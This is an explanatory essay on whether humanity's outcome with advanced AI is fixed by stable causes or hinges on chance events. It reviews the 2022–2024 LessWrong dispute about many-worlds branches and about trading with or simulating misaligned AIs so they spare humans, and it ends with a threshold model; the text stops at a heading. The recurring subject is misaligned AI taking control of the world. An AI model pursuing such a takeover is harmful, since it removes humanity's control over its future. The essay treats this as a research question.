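# Whether the outcome of the transition to advanced AI is overdetermined or contingent on small events

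## The question and the dispute that raised it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often argue about how likely humanity is to come through the development of very capable AI safely. A less familiar argument is about whether small events could change the outcome. Large, stable causes, such as how hard it is to build a safe system, may already determine it, or it may depend on accidents and single decisions. These researchers call an outcome overdetermined if nearly all small changes to the starting point would leave it the same, and contingent if many would change it.

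Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue aims that its makers and humanity would endorse. It is hard because engineers train modern systems rather than programming their aims directly, and a system that behaves well in training may have learned a different aim that produces the same behaviour. A misaligned AI has aims that conflict with human interests. The standard example is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips, and writers in the field use "paperclipper" for any powerful AI whose aims take no account of people.

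In a takeover, misaligned AI gains so much control over the world that humans no longer decide their own future. The transition is a success if humanity survives it with aligned advanced AI, and a failure if misaligned AI ends up in control. Other outcomes are possible, such as a war that stops AI development altogether, but the dispute was about these two.

The transition to advanced AI may be like a boulder rolling down a steep-sided valley, where pebbles knock it slightly off course but the slopes bring it back and it stops in the same place. Or it may be like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys, where a breath of wind decides which side it falls down and even a perfect survey of the ridge would not help anyone predict the result. Which comparison fits may depend on the date, since a ball that was on the ridge in 1950 could be well down one slope by now. Even if small events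 cannot change the outcome, it may be hard to predict, just as a person watching the boulder through fog may have no idea where its valley leads.

### Branches and their weights

The people who argued about this question mostly put it in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett's work of 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) defines a world as the totality of large-scale objects, from stars to grains of sand, in one definite state. In this interpretation, when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, all of them happen, each in its own newly created world. This happens everywhere, inside exploding stars as well as in laboratories. A world therefore has one past and many futures, and the histories form a tree. A branch is one of the histories that grow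 from a shared past, and a branch point is the moment when two of them split.

Branches differ in weight. Physicists write the quantum state of the universe as a sum with one term for each world, and each term carries a number called its amplitude:

Ψ(universe) = α₁Ψ(world 1) + α₂Ψ(world 2) + …

The weight of world *i* is the squared size of its amplitude, |αᵢ|², and all the weights add up to 1. Suppose that an experiment has outcome A with probability 1/3 and outcome B with probability 2/3. On the many-worlds view both outcomes occur, and the B-world has twice the weight of the A-world. Nobody inside the lighter world feels any less real. Simply counting branches would be a mistake, because a world can split again and again without any change in the total weight of its descendants. The surviving share, meaning the fraction of branches from a given branch point that end in success, is thus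 a ratio of weights:

surviving share = (total weight of the branches that succeed) ÷ (total weight of all branches from that point)

The question still makes sense to a reader who doubts that there are many worlds. In textbook quantum mechanics only one outcome occurs, and the squared amplitude gives its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a rule that a believer in many worlds should care about the worlds that follow from the present one in proportion to their weights. Someone who follows this rule will act much like someone who expects a single future and weighs the possible ones by their chances. Philosophers still disagree about how to justify the rule, but the numbers are the same whether there are many worlds or one. "Two percent of branches succeed" can therefore mean that the physical chance of success from now is two percent.

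### The dispute of 2022 to 2024

The argument began with the idea that if humanity succeeds in some branches, the survivors there might offer misaligned AIs in other branches something in exchange for sparing the humans in their power. This could work only if humanity survives in enough branches, because survivors in a small fraction of them would have little to offer the AIs in the many branches where humanity failed.

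Ideas like these predate the dispute. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) traces them to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on the online forum SL4, and finds a brief version in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argued against several such hopes in a post on the forum LessWrong. The post was about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Some newer decision theories allow two agents who can predict each other to cooperate without exchanging a message, and some readers had concluded that an AI following such a theory would leave humanity a few stars out of fellow feeling. Soares replied that such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and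 that people who build one by mistake have given it no reason to give them anything in return.

Soares's post was out by 25 October 2022, when the pseudonymous Noosphere89 (2022) responded to it in *Logical Decision Theories* and asked whether these theories could serve as a final failsafe. The most relevant exchange took place in the comments under Soares's post, where a reader called interstice asked, "What about neighboring Everett branches where humanity succeeds at alignment?" The reader reasoned that unless alignment is close to impossible, those branches should weigh roughly as much as the failed ones, and trade might be feasible.

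Soares answered that assigning success a 20% probability does not imply that 20% of the branches starting from the present succeed. He guessed that "whether we win or lose from the current board position is grossly overdetermined", a line Matolcsi later quoted. He thought people were uncertain about, and fighting over, which way it was determined. He added a rough calculation in which victory would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, and the survivors could hardly buy the losers a single star. He also doubted the trade because survivors would struggle to work out what the AI in another branch had wanted, and might prefer to spend their resources in their own branch.

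Matolcsi published his reply on LessWrong on 29 September 2024. He proposed that a successful humanity should run simulations of worlds like the present one and reward any AI that spared its humans. A real AI, unable to tell whether it was in a simulation, would then have a reason to spare humans too. Matolcsi did not believe that the chance of success was anywhere near as small as Soares's arithmetic implied, even if the outcome was by now mostly settled. He also argued that branches could be counted from two hundred years ago just as well as from the present, because the survivors need only belong to a civilization similar enough to ours to come up with the same plan.

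His second point mostly changes the question. A civilization can be doomed from its position today even if many alternative versions of it, whose histories diverged from its own in the nineteenth century, succeed. Whether the outcome is overdetermined therefore depends on when the alternative histories branch off, and much of the dispute that followed arose because people had different branch points in mind.

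The post drew 173 comments, including some from Soares; Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization; Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong; and Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories under discussion. Soares at first thought Matolcsi was asking the AI to hand over the universe, when he was asking for one planet. Soares withdrew his objection after Greenblatt pointed this out. He then returned to the size of the surviving share, arguing that if the people alive today are the sort who fail at alignment, the branches in which those same people succeed probably make up a very small share, because failure in one branch is correlated with failure in neighbouring branches.

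Some of the disagreement was over what Soares meant by branches that split at the "last minute". Matolcsi took him to mean the final sixty seconds, when everyone would agree that the outcome is settled, but Soares meant whatever stretch of time was relevant, possibly years. Matolcsi was still not persuaded. "The world feels more chaotic than that," he wrote. He described a scenario in which a nuclear attack on Taiwan halts the development of computer chips, while the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalizes the experiments, which succeed. These events have little to do with the facts of computer science, but either might change whether anyone solves alignment in time.

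Soares maintained that the outcome was "probably physically overdetermined one way or another" in the short run, though nobody yet knew which way. He would not be shocked to learn that changing it would have taken much more than a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm. He thought chance could matter far more over decades, because quantum events can change which people are born. He still doubted that, if the present civilization fails, humanity survives in even 1% of the branches that have grown since about 12,000 years ago. These views are compatible because chance could change who is born and most of the resulting populations might fail anyway.

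Greenblatt challenged Soares with a different argument. He suggested that many civilizations, including alien ones, could in effect insure one another, with the competent ones rescuing the rest. He also thought this might work even if only one world exists, provided that the AI chooses as it would have wanted to before it learned which possible history it was in. Matolcsi had thought this kind of trade required real parallel worlds, but he deferred to Greenblatt. Greenblatt also argued with Habryka about how to describe AI takeover to the public. Greenblatt had proposed warning that it would probably kill billions. Habryka said this understated the harm, because losing humanity's whole future would be far worse, and Greenblatt amended his wording to add that takeover would end humanity's control over its future.

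Matolcsi eventually offered Soares a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right about a technical part of the simulation argument. While they were drafting the terms, Soares conceded two points about whether distant survivors could make an offer that the right AIs would accept. Neither concession affected his belief that the outcome is overdetermined, and the participants in the thread never agreed on that question. Their arguments could hardly have settled it, because Soares called his view a guess, Matolcsi appealed to how the world feels, and the calculations on both sides started from invented numbers.

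### What might settle the outcome

If large causes do fix the result, there are three main candidates, and Soares stressed one of them, the technical difficulty of alignment. He contrasted a world where the facts of computer science let civilization bumble its way to aligned AI with one where civilization is nowhere near up to the task. Chance cannot change those facts, which are the same in every branch, but it can change who discovers them and when.

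Incentives may also make the outcome overdetermined. A company that pauses to make its system safe may lose its market to a rival, and a government that restrains its own companies may fear that another state won't do the same. Soares's 2022 post describes a bureaucracy that releases a dangerous AI on the grounds that the competition is close behind. If everyone who could build such a system is under the same pressure, replacing one chief executive or president with another should change little.

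Civilizational competence is a society's ability to notice a danger and act sensibly on it. Soares said he did not know how far argument can shift public opinion, or how sensibly governments would respond to such a shift.

Even if all three causes were perfectly stable, the outcome could still be contingent. If alignment required almost exactly as much as civilization can supply, a slightly better or worse decade would change the outcome.

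On the rival view, a few particular decisions determine the outcome, and the people who make them could easily have decided otherwise or might never have held their posts. Soares himself illustrated this view by wondering how many chance events in the 1880s it would take to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science and had just the right influence on the culture that followed. He said he had no idea how many such routes to success history contains.

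## What it means for an outcome to be overdetermined or contingent

Philosophers usually call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough by itself. In the stock example, several bullets from a firing squad hit a prisoner at once. Any of them would have killed him, so no single soldier could have saved him by refusing to shoot. Soares and Matolcsi used the word differently. They were arguing about whether the outcome would stay the same if the present were slightly different, however many causes it has.

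An outcome can fit one of these meanings without the other. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and the slope of the sides is enough to explain why. The prisoner's death has many sufficient causes but may still depend on a small event. If a messenger was bringing a reprieve and his horse went lame a mile away, the prisoner would have lived had the horse stayed healthy. Having several sufficient causes protects an outcome only against changes that leave at least one of them in place.

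Suppose the technical difficulty of alignment would cause failure by itself, and so would competition between companies and states. Then, as in the firing squad example, a treaty that ended the competition would not prevent failure. A single cause could also make the outcome robust to small changes. Soares relied mostly on technical difficulty, which could be great enough to cause failure whatever accidents occurred, even without another cause.

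Historians face the same question about past events. In *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, Mykola Bakaiev (2019) discusses overdetermined historical events and rejects both the view that everything in history was necessary and the view that everything was contingent.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Yemima Ben-Menahem (2009), in *Historical Necessity and Contingency*, treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. On her account, an event is contingent to the extent that it depends on initial conditions, meaning the state of the world when the story starts. It is necessary, or close to it, if nearly all slightly different beginnings would have led to the same event. A contingent event still has causes, but they had to be arranged in a particular way to produce it.

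*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, by the philosopher James Woodward (2006), applies a similar test to the link between one cause and one effect. Woodward took the idea from David Lewis, who compared two ways of causing a death. In the first, someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, which will kill him unless something very remarkable happens. In the second, Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation that wins a candidate a job. The person who would otherwise have got it takes another job, displacing someone else, and eventually many people have met and married different partners. Their children would never have existed without the letter, so when they die, their deaths depend on it. But any number of accidents along the way would have led to different children. Lewis called the causation in the letter case sensitive and the causation in the shooting insensitive.

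In Woodward's example, a girl named Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock. The bottle would still have broken if she had thrown slightly earlier, a little harder, or on a warmer day. In a second case, Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, he keeps his promise, and the bottle breaks. Her scratch made the difference, but only because of a promise that Billy might easily not have made. Woodward adds that a long chain of causes need not be a sensitive one. A doctor can list a dozen steps between a gunshot and a death, but the number of steps listed doesn't affect the victim's chance of survival.

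### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency famous with a thought experiment in his book *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life to the age of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed of animals from more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again from the same starting point. He concluded that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence would grace the replay" (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*).

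In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher of biology John Beatty found two ideas in Gould's work. One is unpredictability, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Only a few of the many animal lines alive at the time of the Burgess Shale survived, among them *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of the vertebrates. If the survivors were much better adapted than the rest, the same ones would survive each time evolution was replayed. Gould suspected that the extinctions were more like a lottery among animals that were equally well adapted in different ways.

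The other idea is causal dependence, which means that different starting points lead to different outcomes. Life in water is enough to explain why neither whales nor fish have legs. But whales descend from four-legged animals, and natural selection has not completely removed their pelvis. Beatty's example of the opposite case is the marble in the bowl, which comes to rest in the same place wherever it starts.

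Beatty points out that the two ideas can be combined, so that a contingent outcome needed its particular past but was not guaranteed by it. Together they rule out a history in which evolution reaches the same result every time, whether it starts repeatedly from the same point or from many different ones. People in the AI dispute mean that kind of history when they say "overdetermined". In a later blog post with the same title, Beatty wrote that Gould's replay involves sensitivity to initial conditions and something more.

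For AI, the two ideas are hard to separate. Someone who thinks the outcome is overdetermined expects nearly all the branches from today to end alike, and expects the same of nearly all slightly different versions of today. A chance event this morning makes this afternoon slightly different, so whether the branches end alike depends on how much slight differences matter. Biologists have since tested that question on living populations.

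### Outcomes that many paths reach

Sometimes an outcome withstands small changes because a process corrects them. In *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), the philosopher Elliott Sober described explanations that show why an outcome would have come about by any of many routes. A standard example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females.

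*Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* begins its argument with a population in which female births are rarer than male births. A newborn female then has better mating prospects than a newborn male and can expect more offspring. Parents with a genetic tendency to produce daughters therefore have more grandchildren than average, so their genes spread and female births become more common. The advantage fades as the ratio approaches one to one. The same process favours males when they are rarer. A biologist who knows this can explain an even ratio today without knowing what the ratio was ten thousand generations ago.

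Sober's later text *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* lists two of the argument's assumptions, that mating is random and that parents differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. Under those conditions, almost any starting sex ratio leads to the same outcome, but changing the conditions could lead to a different one.

*Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice 2013) argues that many explanations of this kind are so idealized that they do not accurately represent the actual causes. This is relevant to AI because people often ask pessimists how the catastrophe will happen. A pessimist could be right that nearly every path leads to failure without knowing which company or mistake will cause it. But the pessimist then needs some other reason to think that the paths lead to the same place. That reason could be a correcting process, as with the sex ratio, or simply a great distance to cross. Someone who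 tries to jump across a canyon fifty metres wide will fall in from any starting position, even if nothing pushes her back.

### How much depends on one event

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "contingency" more narrowly, calling a state of affairs contingent to the degree that it would not have come about without a few particular actions. The existence of *Jane Eyre* is very contingent, because nobody else would have written that exact novel if Charlotte Brontë had not. MacAskill guesses that the extinction of the glyptodonts, large armoured relatives of the armadillo, about 12,000 years ago was not very contingent. If the hunters who killed the last of them had held back, some other group would probably have killed them later.

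MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turned this into a formula:

contingency = ΔT ÷ T

Here T is how long the state of affairs lasts if a given event happens, and ΔT is how much of that time is due to the event. Contingency is 1 if the state of affairs would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long it lasts. In their example, the state of affairs would have existed in the second and third of four periods anyway, and the event adds the first and fourth. Two of the four periods are due to the event, so the contingency is 1/2. They also sketch a version that compares value instead of time. If the four periods are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, the event adds 9 of the total 15, and the contingency is 0.6.

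When the future is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues replace the durations with expected durations. Suppose a decision by one government raises the chance of a successful transition from 20% to 21%, and success would last equally long either way. The contingency of success on that decision is then 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The outcome as a whole might still depend heavily on accidents, just as a long backgammon game can go either way even though most single rolls barely change the odds. Low contingency on every known decision is therefore poor evidence that the outcome is overdetermined.

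MacAskill also notes that contingency can be high even when a process has only one possible end state, if it takes long enough to get there. This could apply to alignment. Researchers might be bound to solve the problem within a century, but success would still be contingent if someone could build a dangerous system within ten years.

### Four things that a claim has to fix

Except for MacAskill's formula, which concerns a single event, these accounts compare what happened with what would have happened under a range of changes. To say that an outcome is overdetermined, a person has to settle how to describe the outcome, when the story starts, which changes to allow, and how much weight each change gets. The claim then has a definite meaning:

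stability = (weight of the allowed changes that leave the outcome the same) ÷ (weight of all allowed changes)

An outcome is overdetermined if its stability is close to 1, and more contingent the lower its stability is. If the allowed changes are all the ways chance events could turn out after a branch point, weighted by their physical probabilities, then the stability of success is the surviving share. If that share is 1%, failure has a stability of 99%, and a civilization that succeeded would owe its success to a fluke. Soares's claim that the outcome is grossly overdetermined then means that the surviving share is extremely close to 0 or 1.

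An outcome is less stable when it is described in more detail. Woodward observes that almost any solid hit will break a bottle, but a particular pattern of broken glass requires a throw with almost exactly the right momentum. Ben-Menahem likewise treats necessity and contingency as relative to how an outcome is described.

An earlier starting time gives small changes longer to grow. It also allows changes that would no longer be possible later, such as changes to who is born.

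Whether an outcome counts as overdetermined or contingent depends partly on which changes to the circumstances are allowed. Woodward describes a driver who skids on ice at 60 miles an hour and stops on the shoulder of the road, just short of the ditch. Lowering the speed to 55 is a smaller change than lowering it to 30, and the difference can be measured in miles an hour. In other cases people have to judge how far-fetched a change is, partly by how unusual it would be and partly by whether it would mean altering institutions that are normally stable. Woodward admits that these judgments vary with people's interests. He suggests that people name the changes they have in mind, since two people who disagree about whether a steel barrier in front of a bottle is far-fetched can still agree that it would stop a rock thrown at the bottle.

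Unless possible changes are weighted, anyone could make an outcome look stable by listing changes that obviously do not matter, such as a change in the price of tea in China. In Woodward's example, a gene produces a trait only if the organism spends its first week of development between 15°C and 18°C. The link between gene and trait is fragile if other temperatures are common where the organism lives, and much less fragile if they are rare.

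### The First World War

On 28 June 1914 a conspirator in Sarajevo threw a bomb at Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, but failed to hurt him. Later that day the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke dead. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war.

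The outcome "this war in August 1914" was highly contingent if the story starts on the morning of the assassination, since a driver who knew the route might have prevented it. The outcome "some great war between the European powers by 1920" looks more stable. The powers had divided into rival alliances, their generals had plans that depended on mobilizing quickly, and they had already come close to war over Morocco and the Balkans. If Princip had missed, another crisis might have started a war. The earlier crises are ambiguous evidence, though, because the powers had settled each of them without a general war. That may mean that their luck was unlikely to last, or that they were fairly good at avoiding one.

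Whether an outcome is overdetermined depends as much on the starting time as on how the outcome is described. By the evening of 1 August 1914, when Germany had declared war on Russia, few small changes could have stopped the First World War. In 1850 the German Empire did not yet exist, and even the broader outcome may have been far from settled.

Whether an outcome counts as contingent also depends on which changes we consider. A different turn by the driver is a small change. The sudden death of the German emperor would have been a larger change to politics, although a blood clot might have been enough to cause it. The end of the alliance between France and Russia would have mattered more than either, but it was unlikely to happen by accident that summer, so it should get little weight. Two historians could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the war was inevitable,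 because one was considering changes to the driver's route and the other changes to the alliances.

### The same test for AI

The claim that someone will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is probably the most stable of the usual claims about AI. Several companies and states are trying, and if one dropped out, the others would go on. Adding a deadline makes the claim less stable, since a war or a chip shortage could delay the work by years.

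The dispute was mostly about a separate claim, that the first superintelligence is aligned. The claim that a particular laboratory aligns it is more specific and can't be more stable, because every history in which that laboratory succeeds is also one in which somebody does. If five laboratories are equally likely to be first and all five would succeed, the stability is 20% for the claim about any one of them and 100% for the claim that the first superintelligence is aligned. Uncertainty about who will win the race is therefore no evidence that the result for humanity is contingent. Similarly, a nuclear attack on Taiwan like the one in Matolcsi's story would certainly change when and where people build advanced AI, but it counts against Soares only if it would also change whether they align it.

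Even if Soares and Matolcsi had used the same starting time, they would have needed to agree on which changes count as small, and this is hard for human decisions. Most people would call it a small change if a chief executive delayed a release by six months. But if the executive's character and the pressure from rivals make such a delay very unlikely, chance will hardly ever produce it, so few branches will contain it. The outcome could then be overdetermined with respect to accidents but contingent on choices. Woodward notes that when people judge causal claims about human behaviour, they care most about whether different choices would have changed the result. Soares seems to have accidents in mind when he mentions quantum coincidences, whereas someone who blames a particular executive for a catastrophe is thinking of choices.

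### Determinism

A world is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Outcomes in such a world need not be overdetermined, because they can still be highly contingent on small events. Even if a pinball machine obeyed deterministic laws, a tiny difference in how hard the player pulled the plunger would send the ball somewhere else.

An outcome can also be overdetermined in a world where some events are truly random. Nobody can predict when a given radioactive atom will decay, but in almost every possible case, about half the atoms in a visible lump will have decayed after one half-life. Woodward makes a similar point about the second law of thermodynamics, roughly the principle that heat spreads out and differences even out. The law has exceptions, but a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) will follow it from almost any initial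 arrangement.

*Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* frames the question as whether all or most of the possible paths lead to where people ended up. It also argues that historical possibility makes sense in a deterministic world. Woodward adds that a mind that knew every law and every particle would have little use for judgments about sensitivity. But whether a bottle that broke would still have broken in a stronger wind does not depend on what anyone knows.

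The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic, since the quantum state of the universe can develop in only one way, but its branches may or may not all end in the same kind of transition to advanced AI. These branches provide a range of alternatives, each with a weight. In a deterministic world with a single history, people would have to choose the alternatives and weights themselves, perhaps by considering all the starting states that no instrument could tell apart and weighting them equally.

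## Why a 20% chance of success does not mean that 20% of branches succeed

When people say that humanity has a 20% chance of success, they are usually reporting a credence, or degree of belief, which reflects what they don't know as well as any real element of chance. The share of branches in which humanity survives depends only on how the branches turn out, not on what anyone knows about them. The reader interstice inferred this share from a credence when arguing that trade between branches might be feasible.

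Soares answered with an example from physics. Physicists are very confident that nothing travels faster than light, but he thought the chance that they are wrong was probably more than one in a billion. If the limit is a law of nature, no photon ever breaks it, so this estimate does not mean that one photon in every billion does. The estimate measures a person's doubt about the law, and that doubt applies to all photons at once.

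Suppose each branch is a bead, white if it succeeds and black if it fails. There are five bags, one full of white beads and four full of black ones, and someone picks a bag blindly. The first bead drawn from it has a 20% chance of being white, although no bag is 20% white. If that bead is black, so is every other bead in the bag. Now suppose there is instead one large bag in which a fifth of the beads are white. The first bead again has a 20% chance of being white, but if it is black, about a fifth of the others are still white. Soares thinks humanity's situation is closer to the first case, with almost all branches having the same outcome.

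In the 2024 thread under Matolcsi's post, Soares made the same point about a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity is up to the task. Another commenter, Ben Pace, suspected that the thread had become stuck on this point. He distinguished the ratio between quantum worlds from a person's uncertainty about what that ratio is. Both can be stated as a probability about the future, but Pace did not think they had the same implications for how to act.

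Matolcsi understood the distinction and still disagreed with Soares about the physical chance of success. The distinction means that nobody can refute Soares by pointing out that success is fairly likely, but it doesn't show that he is right.

### Two meanings of "world"

The confusion is common partly because people on LessWrong often contrast "worlds" where alignment is easy with "worlds" where it is hard. In the thread *What to read on the informal multi world model*, one user asked what to read about this habit. Another person explained that these worlds are usually just the possibilities in somebody's model of reality, and have almost nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

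Another writer wanted people to stop treating a 20% chance of success as if it meant that 20% of branches succeed. The writer thought it entirely possible, and was tempted to say probable, that AI research will kill everyone in every branch that starts from the present. People much like us may well survive in branches that split from ours centuries ago, but the writer took little comfort in that.

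The same writer compared humanity's situation to a computer program that runs for ten minutes and should return 63. The world splits into a huge number of branches during those ten minutes, but the program returns 63 in essentially all of them. If a programming mistake makes it return 62, it does so in essentially all of them too. Someone watching the screen may not know which number will appear, even though the answer was settled when the program started. The writer asked how anyone could know that humanity's fate is not like this.

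A critic objected that "every branch" was much too strong. If a cosmic ray has a one in 10¹² chance of flipping a given bit in the computer's memory, and the calculation goes wrong only if 200 particular bits flip, the probability of an error is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. That is tiny but not zero, so the calculation does go wrong in some branches. The critic thought that chance affects the Earth, with its weather and other chaotic systems, far more than it affects a computer, so humanity almost certainly survives in some branches. But the critic agreed that most of our uncertainty about AI comes from not knowing which model of the situation is right, rather than from quantum chance.

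Both could be right, because a few freak successes with a combined weight of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ leave the surviving share at practically zero.

Someone else in the discussion argued that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds. The reply was that humanity might die in every future branch, survive in every one, or survive in some and die in others. A person could give these possibilities credences of 79%, 19% and 2%. If survival and extinction have equal weight in the last case, the person's credence in survival is 19% plus half of 2%, or 20%. Yet this person is 98% sure that humanity survives in either all branches or none, and completely sure that the surviving share is not 20%.

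### What differs between branches

Mathematical facts and laws of nature are the same in every branch. For example, a sensible person gives a 50% credence to a digit of pi that nobody has calculated being even, but the digit is the same in every branch. Whether a given training method would produce a superintelligence with the aims its makers intended depends largely on facts of this kind. If all the uncertainty about AI were about such facts, every branch would end the same way.

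Many facts about this civilization are also already fixed, though nobody knows them yet, such as how open the public is to argument. These facts are often different in branches that split off in 1900, but branches that split off this morning have the same institutions, researchers and AI systems, including any undiscovered flaws in those systems. Similarly, after the polls close in an election, commentators may still give each candidate an even chance, but the votes have been cast, and the same candidate will win in nearly every branch that splits off from then on.

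Future accidents can differ between branches that are splitting now. A storm may delay a summit in one branch and miss it in another, or a researcher may catch flu and never have the conversation that would have given her an idea. Of the things people are uncertain about, only these accidents can make some of the branches that split from the present succeed and others fail. But an event can be unpredictable without varying much between branches. Card players don't know what the next card will be, but the order of the deck was set at the last shuffle, so it doesn't vary between branches that split afterwards.

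Once a chance event has happened, it is the same in every branch that starts after it. The weather on a particular day next year differs between branches that start today, but not between branches that start after that day. As the transition gets closer, more of what affects its outcome is already fixed, so the share of branches that succeed tends to move towards 0 or 1. People's credence need not move with it, because the facts that settle the outcome may be hidden. Someone could then reasonably say "20%" every year for ten years while the outcome went from undetermined to settled.

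The share of branches that survive can also change without changing anyone's credence. Suppose a government has to choose between two AI policies, one of which leads to success and the other to failure, and it has no idea which is which. If the ministers' habits and advisers would lead them to the same choice in nearly every branch, then nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail. If the ministers let a quantum device choose with even odds, half of the branches succeed. An outside observer should give success a credence of 50% in both cases. A comment on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the general point that randomizing in this way cannot reduce the overall chance of catastrophe, but can make it more likely that at least a small fraction of branches survives. The commenter thought this would be good only for someone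 with a special reason to care about that fraction. Hoping for rescue by the survivors would be such a reason.

### A model with a threshold

A small model shows how much credence can differ from the share of branches that survive. Nobody in the dispute proposed this model, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that success requires a certain level of ability, the difficulty *D*. It is the same in every branch, but nobody knows what it is. The civilization has an average ability *C*, its capacity, which everyone knows. Accidents make it do a little better in some branches and a little worse in others. This chance variation follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, which measures the typical size of the shift. A branch succeeds if

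*C* + chance variation > *D*

For any particular difficulty, the surviving share is then

surviving share = Φ((*C* − *D*) ÷ *s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 that lies below *x*. The share depends only on how far the difficulty is from the capacity, measured in standard deviations.

Let *C* be 1 and *s* be 0.01, so that accidents typically shift the civilization's ability by about 1%. Let *D* be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. By symmetry, the credence in success is 50%. The surviving share changes very quickly near the threshold:

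| Difficulty *D* | Surviving share |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.99997% |
| 0.98 | 97.7% |
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.02 | 2.3% |
| 1.05 | 0.00003% |
| 1.50 | about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ |

The share lies between 1% and 99% only if the difficulty is between about 0.977 and 1.023, which has about a 2.3% chance. Someone with these beliefs should be almost certain that the outcome is overdetermined, but have no idea which way. This is the position Soares described.

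Now suppose that our own branch fails. The people in it may want to know how the sibling branches are doing, meaning the others that grew from the same branch point. The failure is evidence that alignment was difficult, so they should no longer treat all values of *D* between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Each value should count in proportion to how often it leads to failure. If *p* is the surviving share for a given difficulty, the average over the failing cases is

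mean share after failure = average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ chance of failure

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that our branch fails while a sibling picked at random succeeds. It is close to zero unless the difficulty is close to the capacity, because otherwise either *p* or 1 − *p* is tiny. When the difficulty is spread evenly around the capacity, the average works out as *s* times the density of *D*, divided by the square root of pi. The density here is 0.5, because *D* is spread over a range of length 2. The calculation is then

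(0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 1.772) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.0056

or about 0.56%. Before anyone knew the result, a randomly chosen branch had a 50% chance of success. Once our branch has failed, a randomly chosen sibling has about one chance in 177. The correlation between branches is thus very strong in this model, even though every branch has its own independent accidents.

The average is still much higher than the surviving share in a typical failure. In the median failing case, the difficulty is 1.5, so the civilization falls short by 0.5, or 50 standard deviations. The surviving share is then about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵, which is effectively zero.

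### Near misses

The mean is far above the median because a few near misses supply almost all of it. About 97% of the mean comes from the roughly 2% of failures in which the difficulty is within two standard deviations of the capacity. Half of the mean comes from about 0.4% of failures, in which the civilization was good enough on average but its people happened to live in an unlucky branch. In those cases, about 71% of the sibling branches succeed.

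Similarly, a lottery ticket is probably worthless, but its average value may be fifty pence because a few tickets win a great deal. Someone in a failed branch can believe both that the surviving share of branches is probably negligible and that the expected share is not. People who argue about rescue may seem to disagree when one is thinking of the typical case and the other of the average.

The mean after failure is roughly proportional to *s*, as long as accidents are small compared with the uncertainty about difficulty. If *s* is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the mean rises to 5.6%. The median failure is then only five standard deviations from success, and about three in ten million of its branches succeed. If *s* is 1, so that accidents matter as much as the uncertainty about difficulty, the mean is about 41% and the median about 37%. Interstice would then be roughly right that successful branches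 weigh as much as failed ones. Estimating how large chance variation really is requires evidence from outside the model.

A person who is unsure about *s* should average over its possible values, which gives the larger ones the most influence. Someone who is 90% confident that *s* is 0.01 and 10% confident that it is 0.1 should expect a share of about 1.1% after failure, nearly twice the original figure. About half of that share comes from the less likely value.

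The mean share of neighbouring branches that succeed, after a failure in ours, also depends on the credence in success. If *D* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5, while *C* and *s* stay at 1 and 0.01, the credence is 20% and the mean share is about 0.14%, or one branch in 700. Someone who took the 20% to be the share would overestimate this mean by a factor of about 140.

The assumption that difficulty is spread evenly also matters, because only the density of difficulty near humanity's capacity affects the mean. Someone who thought alignment was probably either quite easy or far beyond us would expect a share lower than 0.56% after failure, even with the same 50% credence in success. The expected share would be higher for someone who thought the difficulty was probably close to what humanity can manage.

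The figure of 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ is much less reliable than the 0.56%, because it comes from the extreme edge of a bell curve, where the curve is a poor guide to real accidents. A civilization that is far from solving alignment could succeed without thousands of small pieces of luck if a single disaster stopped AI research for a century and gave it time. If one branch in a million succeeds in some such way, however difficult alignment is, the median share after failure rises from 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ to about one in a million, while the mean barely changes. The model therefore gives good reason to think that the typical share could be very small, but not to trust any particular estimate as extreme as 10⁻⁵⁴⁵.

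### Whether credence should equal the expected share

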